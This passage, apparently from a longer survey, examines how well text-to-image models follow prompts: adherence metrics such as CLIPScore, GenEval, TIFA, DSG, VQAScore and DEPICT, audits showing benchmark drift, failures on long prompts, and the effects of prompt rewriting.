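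None of the three settings gives him upright walls with the door on the left, though a friend would have understood from the sketch that he wanted both. The control strength scales the lines he meant and the lines he got wrong by the same factor. SmartControl wouldn't help much, because it looks for conflicts between the map and the prompt, and both describe a cottage. With LooseControl, he could place one box for the cottage and another for the tree. That would straighten the walls, but the cottage's box doesn't specify where the door goes. A method that matches objects to regions, like that of Bourouis and colleagues, comes closest to what he needs, if it recognises the door as a door. Of his three pictures, the one with the sagging roof would score highest on the re-extraction test.

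## How is adherence to a prompt measured, and how reliable are the measures?

A program can check whether a picture follows an edge map by extracting a new edge map from the picture and comparing the two. This doesn't work for a text prompt, because many different sentences can describe the same picture equally well. People are the best judges of whether a picture fits its prompt, but paying several of them to judge every picture from every new generator is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use software instead.

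### From one similarity score to a list of questions

The prompt "four bicycles in front of a cow" has four atoms: "four", "bicycles", "in front of", and "cow". A generator given this prompt might draw five bicycles.

CLIPScore is the oldest and cheapest of the common measures. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions written for a given photograph, and image researchers later turned it round to grade pictures made for a given caption. The score depends on the angle between CLIP's vector t for the text and its vector v for the picture:

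CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(t, v), 0)

In practice the cosine runs from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. Many papers omit the factor. The scores of about 31 that Jiang and Ma reported for Stable Diffusion 1.5 look like plain cosines multiplied by 100.

CLIPScore is fairly good at detecting a wrong object. When Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption got the higher score 87% of the time. But CLIPScore summarises the whole sentence in a single vector. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes measures of this type as bag-of-words matchers, which register the words but mostly lose how they fit together. If a prompt asks for four bicycles with a cow behind them, adding a fifth bicycle or putting the cow in front may hardly change the score.

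*GenEval* replaces the single similarity with separate checks. An object detector, trained on photographs of 80 everyday kinds of object, finds the things in the picture and draws a box around each. Simple rules then do the rest. For a count, the program counts the boxes in which the detector has at least 90% confidence. For a position, it compares the centres of two boxes. For a colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey, and has CLIP choose among a list of basic colours. The score for one picture x is all or nothing:

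s(x) = 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0

A picture with even one bicycle more than the prompt specifies scores zero. The benchmark averages the picture scores within each of six tasks, then averages the six results. Its 553 prompts are simple, such as "a photo of three apples", and none specifies more than four of any object.

In the original tests, people gave 6,000 annotations on 1,200 pictures. *GenEval* agreed with them 83% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80% with the best possible pass mark for each task, so *GenEval*'s overall lead was small, but on counting it was 22 percentage points. The detector already had trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same kind, as did the colour check with objects that have holes.

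A detector knows only its own list of objects. TIFA gets round this with questions. A language model reads the prompt and writes questions with their expected answers, a vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match:

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here aᵢ is the expected answer to question i, âᵢ is the answer from the picture, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The picture with five bicycles would get 3 out of 4 if the questions correspond to the atoms, but they may not. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, found that the language model often skips parts of a long prompt or writes questions about things that the prompt doesn't mention.

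Davidsonian Scene Graphs (DSG) tidy this up. All questions have yes-or-no answers, none overlap, and some depend on others. "Are the bicycles white?" makes no sense if there are no bicycles, so it hangs below "Are there bicycles?" in a graph. A question counts as satisfied only if it and every question above it get a yes:

DSG = (1/N) Σ 1[yes to question i and to all questions it depends on]

VQAScore goes back to a single number. It puts the whole prompt into one question, whether the image shows this, and reads off how much probability the judge model gives to the answer "Yes":

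VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question containing the prompt)

Keeping the sentence whole lets the judge consider which objects are in front of others, but it doesn't show which part of the picture is wrong.

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with GenEval 2, combines the two ideas. It has one question per atom, built from the same templates as the prompts so that none is missing, and it keeps the judge's probability for each correct answer instead of rounding it to right or wrong. The score is the mean of these probabilities, either arithmetic or geometric. Say the judge gives 0.95 for the bicycles, 0.9 for the cow, 0.9 for "in front of" and 0.1 for "four":

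Arithmetic mean: (0.95 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.71

Geometric mean: (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) = 0.53

The arithmetic mean hides the failure, because a picture with 0.71 on every atom would get the same score and might be entirely correct. The geometric mean falls further when the count is wrong, but it doesn't show whether one atom clearly failed or the judge was unsure of all four. It's also easy to misread as the chance that the whole picture is right. If the four judgments were independent, that chance would be the product of their scores, which is only 0.08. A single failure also lowers the geometric mean less when the prompt is longer. With ten atoms, nine at 0.95 and one at 0.1, it is 0.76, although that picture fails just as surely as the one with five bicycles.

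The same thing happens in real data. For all eight generators that Kamath and colleagues tested, the geometric mean, averaged over a benchmark, was 3 to 14 points higher than the share of pictures that people passed. For the four most recent generators, the arithmetic mean was within 2 points of people's atom-by-atom verdicts. The geometric mean is still useful for ranking pictures, but a score of 45% does not mean that 45% of the pictures are right.

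### The GenEval audit

For about three years, developers of new image generators used GenEval as a standard test, often to report gains of 2 or 3 points over the previous best. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues checked whether its scores still agreed with human judgment. For each of eight generators, three people judged whether the pictures made from GenEval's 553 prompts matched those prompts. Six of the generators had been trained on expanded prompts, so the researchers also tested those six with versions of the prompts that a language model had made longer and more detailed. The two rounds produced 23,226 annotations. Annotators rated picture quality in a separate question, so that an ugly picture could still be accepted if it followed the prompt. The columns below give the percentage of pictures accepted by people and by GenEval, and the gap is the human figure minus GenEval's.

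| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, expanded prompts | GenEval, expanded prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| SDXL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
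| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

GenEval's scores differ from human judgments by about 3 points for the two generators released before the benchmark, but by 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. With expanded prompts, GenEval ranks Qwen-Image first and Gemini fourth, while human judgments reverse those positions. GenEval shows clear differences among the four newest generators, but all four had more or less solved the test. People accepted about 95% or more of the pictures from each, and with 553 pictures per generator, differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

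Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to the detector staying the same while the generated pictures changed. The detector learned what a dining table looks like from photographs that usually show tables from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised the table in a 2022 picture from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but in a 2025 picture from Bagel it detected a bench and no dining table. Every generator has its own style, and the further that style is from the detector's training photographs, the more good pictures fail.

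Part of the growing gap would have appeared even if the judge had not got any worse. Suppose it misjudges a share e of the correct pictures and the same share of the incorrect ones, and that people accept a share h. Then

gap = eh − e(1 − h) = e(2h − 1)

With e = 0.17, which fits GenEval's original 83% agreement, the gap is −2.6 points at h = 42.5% and 14.7 points at h = 93.1%, both close to what the audit found. For a weak generator, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pictures cancel out in the average. A strong generator makes few bad pictures that could be wrongly accepted, so nearly every error is a wrong rejection. The small gap for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was therefore partly luck and doesn't show that GenEval used to judge individual pictures well.

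But this arithmetic can't fully explain the gaps. People accepted almost the same share of pictures from Qwen-Image and Gemini, but the gaps are 11.0 and 17.7 points. With expanded prompts, people's acceptance rates for FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image are half a point apart, but the gaps are 15.7 and 7.6 points. Something about how the pictures look must account for those differences, as the drift explanation predicts.

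A second audit had a similar result. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that generates a picture, checks it against a list of requirements, and then edits it or starts again. GenEval marked 227 of the system's pictures wrong, but GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them (83.7%) as matching the prompt. These included all 19 rejected pictures for prompts that specified only one or two objects, and 35 of the 41 for counting prompts. If these classifications are right, the system's GenEval score would rise from 90% to about 98%.

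GPT-5.5 is itself a judge model and may be too lenient. Mun and colleagues also re-examined only the rejected pictures, so their figure doesn't measure how many bad pictures GenEval accepted. The human audit still makes their figure believable. GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, but people found only 6.9% of all Gemini's pictures wrong, so at least 72% of those rejections must have been mistakes.

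*RAISE* (2026) appeared about three months after the audit by Kamath and colleagues, yet it presents a GenEval score of 0.94 as a main result and still describes the benchmark as correlating strongly with human judgment.

### Newer judges can drift too

A modern vision-language model could replace the old detector, but it also learns from the pictures that exist when its developers train it, so it can also become less reliable on newer generators. Kamath and colleagues tested this with three versions of the same judge: Qwen2-VL from August 2024, Qwen2.5-VL from January 2025 and Qwen3-VL from September 2025. They measured how often each one gave a correct picture a higher score than an incorrect one (AUROC). With VQAScore, each judge did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones.

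This result is better evidence of drift than the GenEval gaps, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many pictures are correct. But later generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to catch, even in a familiar style.

Soft-TIFA's geometric version lost less accuracy on the newer generators. Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions about single atoms stay more accurate when image style changes than one question about the whole prompt does, but they don't promise that this will last. Although many benchmarks use GPT-4o as a judge, they advise against it because OpenAI keeps changing the model and may withdraw it, which would make old scores impossible to reproduce.

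### Do the question-based measures beat CLIPScore?

The inventors of new measures usually show that their scores correlate better with human ratings than CLIPScore does, on pictures they picked themselves. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduced a less subjective test, which uses pictures with a known number of errors for each of 165 prompts. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one group of pictures has no fruit, another has a blue shirt, and a third has both faults. A good measure only has to score the pictures with both faults below those with one, so nobody has to decide whether missing fruit is worse than a wrong shirt.

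The question-based measures had the most difficulty with mistakes that image generators had made on their own, rather than errors the researchers had arranged. On these pictures, the correlation between score and number of errors was 69% for CLIPScore, 73% for DSG with GPT-4V answering the questions, and 62% for DSG with a weaker model, InstructBLIP. On a second test, of how clearly a measure separates groups of pictures with different errors, CLIPScore scored 90% and DSG with GPT-4V scored 77%. CLIPScore also needs about a million times less computation.

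The second test somewhat overstates how well CLIPScore performs. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, regardless of which group scored higher. The groups are also small, with three or four pictures on average. If scores never tie, two groups of three with no real difference between them would average 57%. CLIPScore's scores almost never tie, while counts of yes-or-no answers often do. Saxon and colleagues point out that ties also distort the first test, but in the opposite direction. The results suggest that using questions helps a little if a strong model answers them and can make the measure worse if a weak one does.

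Wiles and colleagues also compared the measures, on 2,000 prompts and four generators, and their results help to explain the disagreement. When people rated single pictures, CLIP's similarity correlated with the ratings at only 0.13 to 0.26, while DSG reached 0.35 to 0.47. When people chose the better of two pictures for the same prompt, CLIP's choice matched theirs more often than DSG's did, by 54% to 50% on one half of the prompts and 67% to 58% on the other. Saxon and colleagues also compared pictures within a prompt, which evidently suits CLIPScore. It is much less useful for comparing how well pictures fit different prompts.

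### Human verdicts depend on the form

All these comparisons treat human judgment as the truth. Wiles and colleagues tested how stable that truth is by collecting over 100,000 ratings of the same pictures on four different forms:

- a rating from 1 to 5 for the whole picture
- a mark on each word of the prompt for whether the picture shows it
- yes-or-no answers to a list of DSG questions
- a choice between two pictures side by side

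The type of rating collected could change which model appeared to follow prompts better. On prompts taken from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Google's Imagen when raters gave an overall rating or marked individual words, but Imagen won when they answered questions or compared images side by side. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Raters agreed with one another most on the detailed forms and least on the side-by-side choice. Some prompts were hard to rate on any form. "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" needs a rater who knows the drink, and judging "a futuristic sculpture" depends on taste. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed, the forms conflicted less often, and on the set of prompts written to test particular skills they did not conflict at all. But removing the prompts that people disagree about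 makes the test easier and possibly less like what users ask for.

### The judges of 2026

Ramos and colleagues found an error in how DSG and Soft-TIFA handle negation. Both count yes as the correct answer to every question. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", a language model tends to produce the question "Are there cars?", so a picture that correctly shows no cars loses points. In an example from Wiles and colleagues, DSG gave all four generators 0.25 for this prompt, although people rated their pictures as right or nearly right.

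DEPICT, the measure that Ramos and colleagues propose, has the judge answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone, and scores how well the answers agree:

agreement = P(yes | picture) × P(yes | prompt) + P(no | picture) × P(no | prompt)

If the probability of "yes" to the question about cars is 0.02 from the picture and 0.05 from the prompt, with the rest on "no", the agreement is 0.93, whereas treating "yes" as the fixed correct answer would give 0.02. Questions that the prompt doesn't settle get little weight. DEPICT then averages the result with a VQAScore-style question about the whole prompt. On a test of choosing the right caption from four, many of them with negations, scoring by agreement raised accuracy from 19%, which is worse than guessing, to 88%. VQAScore reached 85% without special treatment of negation, because its single question contains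 the word "no".

In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge how well pictures follow their prompts. It learned from 250,000 examples, without any human ratings, by imitating the questions and scores that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote for pictures from 36 generators. The small model writes its own questions for each picture and scores image quality as well as adherence. Its size reduces the compute needed for judging, but it presumably also misses problems that the large model misses.

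Ramos and colleagues compared most of these measures on three sets of human ratings. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the measure ranks the pictures in the same order as people do.

| Measure | Judge model | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| DSG | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
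| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| DynEval | trained from Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

CLIPScore is far behind here. These correlations mix pictures for many different prompts, so this fits the pattern Wiles and colleagues found. The choice between VQAScore and DEPICT matters less than the choice of judge model. No formula is best on every test set. Kamath and colleagues found the geometric version of Soft-TIFA slightly better than VQAScore on their own templated prompts (AUROC of 94.5% against 92.4%), but the arithmetic version does clearly worse than VQAScore on two of the three sets above. DEPICT's designers acknowledge that because the same model gives both answers, a bias that affects both looks like agreement.

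Even a measure that tracks human ratings well over thousands of pictures can register improvements that people hardly notice. Mun and colleagues ran their system on 200 varied prompts and raised the average VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896, a gain of the size that papers often announce as progress. They then showed volunteers the pictures from before and after, without saying which was which. The volunteers preferred the new pictures for fit to the prompt 54% of the time, with ties counted as half, and the difference was not statistically significant.

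### A score without the user

Each of these formulas takes only the picture and the prompt as inputs, so none includes U(x), how well the picture suits the person who asked for it. Even a perfect judge of whether a picture matches its prompt would therefore pass the race organiser's toy bicycles on a desk and fail the poster she sent to the printer.

Human raters can't measure intent either, because they also see only the prompt and the picture. In the GenEval audit, a template had generated the prompts from random words, so they expressed no one's intent. Marjit and colleagues started from prompts written by real users, but a model judged the pictures, and the users never saw them. When raters disagreed about "a futuristic sculpture", the person who wrote the prompt could have said what it meant. In this research, "agreement with human judgment" means agreement with how people other than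 the writer read the prompt.

The audit's scores did not measure whether the images matched the details added by prompt expansion. The generator received the expanded prompt, but Kamath and colleagues, following normal practice, had the pictures judged against the original. If the language model had moved the organiser's bicycles to a beach at sunset, the score would have stayed the same.

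## How much of a detailed prompt do current image models carry out?

In the best results that Kamath and colleagues report for the GenEval 2 benchmark, from late 2025, people found 85.3% of the requested atoms (the separate details in a prompt) in pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image, but only 35.8% of the pictures got every atom right. The benchmark has 800 prompts, including the one for four white bicycles and three plastic cows. Each prompt has three to ten atoms, with 100 prompts at each length. Qwen-Image worked from prompts that a language model had expanded. With the original prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did best, at 84.4% of atoms and 31.0% of prompts.

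### How small errors add up

Most of the gap between the two percentages arises because a prompt succeeds only if all its atoms do. If each atom succeeds independently with probability p, a prompt with n atoms succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.853, that is 62% for three atoms and 20% for ten. The average over the eight lengths is 38%, close to Qwen-Image's 35.8%.

But the average doesn't show what happens to long prompts. The table compares this formula's predictions, based on each model's share of correct atoms (84.4% for Gemini and 82.0% for Qwen-Image), with the results for the original prompts.

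| Atoms in the prompt | Gemini, predicted | Gemini, actual | Qwen-Image, predicted | Qwen-Image, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 55% | 58% |
| 4 | 51% | 58% | 45% | 46% |
| 5 | 43% | 42% | 37% | 40% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| 7 | 31% | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| 8 | 26% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 22% | 12% | 17% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 14% | 2% |

The formula works well for prompts of up to six atoms, but both models do much worse than it predicts on longer ones. Over the four longest lengths together, Gemini completed 13.5% of prompts against a predicted 24%, and Qwen-Image completed 9% against a predicted 19%. Each actual figure in the table is based on about 50 pictures, so a single row could be off by several points, but the shortfall is too large to be chance.

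Fewer pictures passed than the formula predicts, so atoms seem to become harder when there are many of them. If the errors had been concentrated in a few pictures, more would have passed than predicted. A model with independent errors would complete only 4% of ten-atom prompts if it got about 72% of atoms right, well below Gemini's overall 84%.

At a success rate of 18% per try, four tries have a 55% chance of producing at least one correct picture, compared with 15% at a success rate of 4%. To complete 90% of ten-atom prompts on the first try, a model would have to get about 99% of atoms right.

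### Numbers, positions and actions

Kamath and colleagues also break the human verdicts down by kind of atom:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 55% | 30% | 22% | 12% | 18% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 44% |
| Bagel | 93% | 76% | 56% | 51% | 58% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 86% | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99% | 91% | 70% | 70% | 87% |

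The better models almost always include the right objects, but they get about three in ten counts wrong, even though the benchmark never asks for more than seven of anything. People were much more lenient than software in judging actions, which are the verbs that link two animals, such as "chasing" or "jumping over". For the four newer models, people accepted 65% of actions on average, while Qwen3-VL, the judge model behind Soft-TIFA, gave actions an average score of 31%.

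Multiplying Gemini's rates for the organiser's seven atoms (two objects, two attributes, two counts and a position) gives a 28% chance of a correct picture, or 57% without the two counts. FLUX.1-dev's picture for this prompt got both counts wrong and everything else right, according to Qwen3-VL.

The same calculation helps explain the failures on long prompts. One ten-atom prompt asks for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Gemini's rates for these kinds of atoms predict 22%, so the mix of counts and relations in such prompts doesn't account for the 4%, which is probably due to crowding.

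Counting used to be much worse. For *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure and had people judge the pictures from five open models, most of them from 2024. All five models scored zero on the prompts about numbers of objects. FLUX.1-dev scored 93% on colours attached to particular objects. It wrote a three-token text correctly 84% of the time and a ten-token text 40% of the time, but never a 50-token text.

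### Easy tests and hard tests in 2026

The GenEval audit showed that simple prompts are now largely solved. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a model with no training on human preferences that scored 0.95 on prompts for two objects and 0.85 on prompts about position. FLUX.1-dev had scored 0.22 on position. The new model's weakest results were 0.78 for counting and 0.71 for giving two objects different colours. These scores come from GenEval's automatic scorer, which tends to reject good pictures, so the true rates are probably higher.

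Real requests can be much longer. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 310 of the longest and most demanding prompts from a public arena, a website where users submit a prompt and vote on the pictures that competing models make from it. The selected prompts average about 430 words, and a language model turned each one into about 30 yes-or-no questions. A picture's score is the share of questions it passes. As in DSG, a picture that leaves out an object fails every question about that object.

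| System | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | DSG | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 0.934 | 8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 0.942 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 0.914 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.954 | 0.917 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 0.954 | 0.921 | 14 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 0.959 | 0.938 | 27 |
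| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.961 | 0.928 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.947 | 0.913 | 22 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 0.837 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 42 |

Nearly every system now does well on two older tests, DPG-Bench (with prompts of about 70 words) and DSG. Imagen 4 Ultra trails the leader by one point on DPG-Bench but by more than 17 points on the hard prompts. A developer who looked only at DPG-Bench would conclude that the two systems follow prompts about equally well.

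The top score of 0.855 is the share of questions passed, not the share of pictures that were entirely right. If each picture faced 30 independent questions at that rate, fewer than 1% of pictures would pass them all. The real share may be higher, because one missing object causes several failures at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer pictures. But of the two pictures from the top system that Ban and colleagues examine in detail, a portrait failed about 17 of 74 questions, including ones about a lip ring and the wording of a tattoo, and a city view failed about 10 of 67.

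Most arena prompts are shorter than these, but a typical one still yields 17 questions. A model that passed 97% of such questions, about the best score on DPG-Bench, would get the whole prompt right only 60% of the time.

Checklists are especially useful for long prompts because a single similarity score is unreliable for them. In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two pictures better followed a prompt of 250 words or more. CLIPScore matched their choice 48.5% of the time, no better than chance.

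Gemini 3 Pro Image's lead is less certain than it looks in the table, because Google's own models wrote the questions and judged the pictures. When Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the questions instead, Grok Imagine nearly tied with Gemini, at 0.803 against 0.802. The rest of the ranking hardly changed.

Ban and colleagues call arena rank a weak proxy for prompt adherence, which seems a little strong. The two rankings in the table correlate at about 0.64, and most of the disagreement comes from Recraft V4 and Hunyuan Image 3.0. Ban and colleagues are probably right that voters sometimes care more about looks than about details. But arena voters also wrote the prompts, so unlike a judge model, they know what they wanted. When a voter prefers the picture that misses a detail, the detail may not have mattered to them.

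### Prompts chosen to be hard

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) was designed to find where the best models fail. Its 801 prompts average 199 words, and each contains at least one demanding requirement, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. A judge model first answers easy questions, such as whether there are any dice, and a picture that fails any of these scores zero. For most of the hard questions, the judge then draws boxes or lines on the picture, and a program uses them to count or measure. On 117 questions that needed such drawings, using them raised the judge's agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%.

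Under the strict score, a picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement (there are 2.2 on average). The relaxed score gives partial credit. GPT-4.1 rated how attractive the pictures were from 0 to 10.

| System | Relaxed score | Strict score | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 56.1 | 40.5 | 4.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 52.4 | 37.5 | 4.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 40.0 | 23.9 | 5.08 |
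| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 28.4 | 15.1 | 4.62 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 29.6 | 14.9 | 5.51 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 23.4 | 10.2 | – |
| FLUX.2 dev | 10.3 | 3.5 | – |
| Qwen-Image | 5.7 | 2.2 | – |

The first two systems are language models that write a web page whose code draws the picture, without using an image generator. A program can draw 23 dice by repeating one instruction 23 times, and place each die at exact coordinates. The resulting images look worse than GPT-Image-2.5's, though GPT-4.1 rated them about as attractive as Seedream's.

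These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that several models had failed. The five models they used for this filtering included GPT-Image-2 but not GPT-Image-2.5, so the newer model's lead over the older one is probably somewhat exaggerated. The scores also exclude pictures in which the judge model can't locate the relevant objects. This happens more often with weak models and may inflate their scores.

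The overall scores are stable between runs. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 on the first run and 14.2 on the second. Scores for the nine separate skills are less stable, and one fell from 20.5 to 13.5.

Unlike Ban and colleagues, Hu and colleagues find a strong correlation between their scores and ratings in three arenas. The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds, because Hu and colleagues tested models from very weak to very strong, which almost any measure can put in roughly the right order. Ban and colleagues compared only leading commercial systems, which are harder to separate. GenOlympiad also has an exception to the correlation, as Nano Banana Pro has the best score of any image model but only a middling arena position.

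### What prompt rewriting adds

In many image services, a language model expands or rewords the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. This is called prompt rewriting. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, "a photo of two backpacks" becomes a description of one black and one navy blue backpack side by side on a wooden floor, with added zips, soft lighting and a photographic style.

Rewriting the prompts raised the share of GenEval 2 prompts completed from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1-dev and from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% for Gemini. Developers often train image models on long captions written by other models, as Hayes and colleagues note, so a long prompt resembles the training text more than a short one does. That would explain why models improve even though rewriting adds no new requests that the test checks.

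On harder prompts, it matters which model does the rewriting. Hu and colleagues tried two rewriters with GPT-Image-2.5. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for this job, moved the strict score from 14.9 to 15.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model, raised it to 33.0. Because Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol draw the pictures itself with code, it's possible to see which problems come from working out what to draw and which from drawing it. These are strict scores for four of the nine skills:

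| System | Hidden calculation | Text | Quantity and precision | Space and perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 alone | 6.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| With PromptEnhancer-32B | 15.2 | 26.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| With GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting | 55.8 | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 53.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 |

The dice prompt is an example of a hidden calculation because it gives the total but not the faces. A rewriter can work out that 16 sixes and 7 fives make 131 and put those in the prompt, so the image model only has to draw them. On this skill and on text, GPT-Image-2.5 with a good rewriter does as well as GPT-5.6 Sol does with code, so most of its failures in these two areas came from not having worked out the answer.

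Rewriting helps less with quantities and not at all with space and perspective, where code scores much higher. The image model's drawing seems to be the weak point here. The fall from 18.4 to 12.5 may be partly noise, since GPT-Image-2.5 scored 16.5 without rewriting on the second run.

A rewriter can also raise a score by tailoring prompts to the test. *Lens* (2026) publishes the instructions its developers gave the rewriter for GenEval. The developers told it that GenEval uses object detection and rewards clear objects, exact counts and correct colours. They also gave it the metadata listing what the picture must contain, and told it to follow the metadata wherever it differs from the prompt. Ordinary users have no such list, so the score partly reflects the rewriter's access to information about the test.

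Rewriting a prompt can hinder people who have a particular picture in mind. In the backpack example, a person who wanted any two backpacks gets a better picture, but one who imagined two red ones on a mountain path gets a wooden floor instead of the path.

### Why parts of a prompt go missing

Image models miss details partly because of how they process text. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DETAILMASTER*, tested 12 models on 4,116 prompts that describe real photographs in about 285 tokens each. They propose four causes of failure: text encoders that can't process the whole prompt, encoders that parse complicated descriptions badly, too many details about one subject, and training captions that are too short. The captions in two widely used datasets average 10.5 and 20.2 tokens.

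Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which are limited to CLIP's 77 tokens, got 6% and 10% of the relationships between objects right. DeepFloyd IF, whose T5 encoder has a higher limit, did only slightly better at 12%. ParaDiffusion, which builds on SDXL and was trained on long, dense captions, reached 25.5%. Jiao and colleagues conclude that such captions matter more than token capacity. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, but it is consistent with the experiment described earlier, in which image models still followed complex prompts after losing most of the encoder's contribution.

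Jiao and colleagues compared accuracy across prompt lengths for ten of their 12 models, leaving out the two with the 77-token limit. Accuracy fell steadily as prompts got longer for all ten, which agrees with the crowding in GenEval 2. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, the best of the 12, got 63% of relationships right.

Another common explanation is that models bind attributes to the wrong object, and Kamath and colleagues blame this for many of the attribute errors in GenEval 2. In long prompts, though, missing objects seem to account for more of the failures. In the *DETAILMASTER* results, FLUX.1-dev got 51% of the requested object attributes right overall, but 89% counting only objects that appeared in the picture. So about 42% of the attributes belonged to missing objects, and only about 6% were wrong on objects that were there. The model that judged the images was fairly small and may have overlooked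 some objects, which would make the 42% figure too high.

A prompt can also fail because it is unusual. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A butterfly is in a bee's hive", for which a model often draws a butterfly on a flower. Butterflies and flowers appear together so often in the training pictures that the model adds a flower when the prompt mentions a butterfly, which leaves no room for the hive. Huberman and colleagues call this a contextual contradiction, although nothing in the sentence itself is contradictory.

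They looked for the cause in the attention between each part of the picture and each word. For "a howling wolf", the word "howling" affected both the wolf's mouth and a moon that wasn't in the prompt. For "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" and "dart" both affected the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger effect, and the picture showed the woman with a pen.

The order in which a picture forms makes this worse. Given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model's first rough estimates already show night and a moon. The layout is fixed by the time the details form, so "midday" can no longer change it.

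Huberman and colleagues therefore change the prompt during sampling. A language model looks for a contradiction in the prompt and writes a substitute without it for the early steps. In this case, the sampler starts with a dog and a bird at midday, then switches to the wolf and the bat once the daylight scene has taken shape. Each substitute animal has to match the shape and behaviour of the one it replaces. When they started with a rat in place of the bat, nothing in the layout was flying, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

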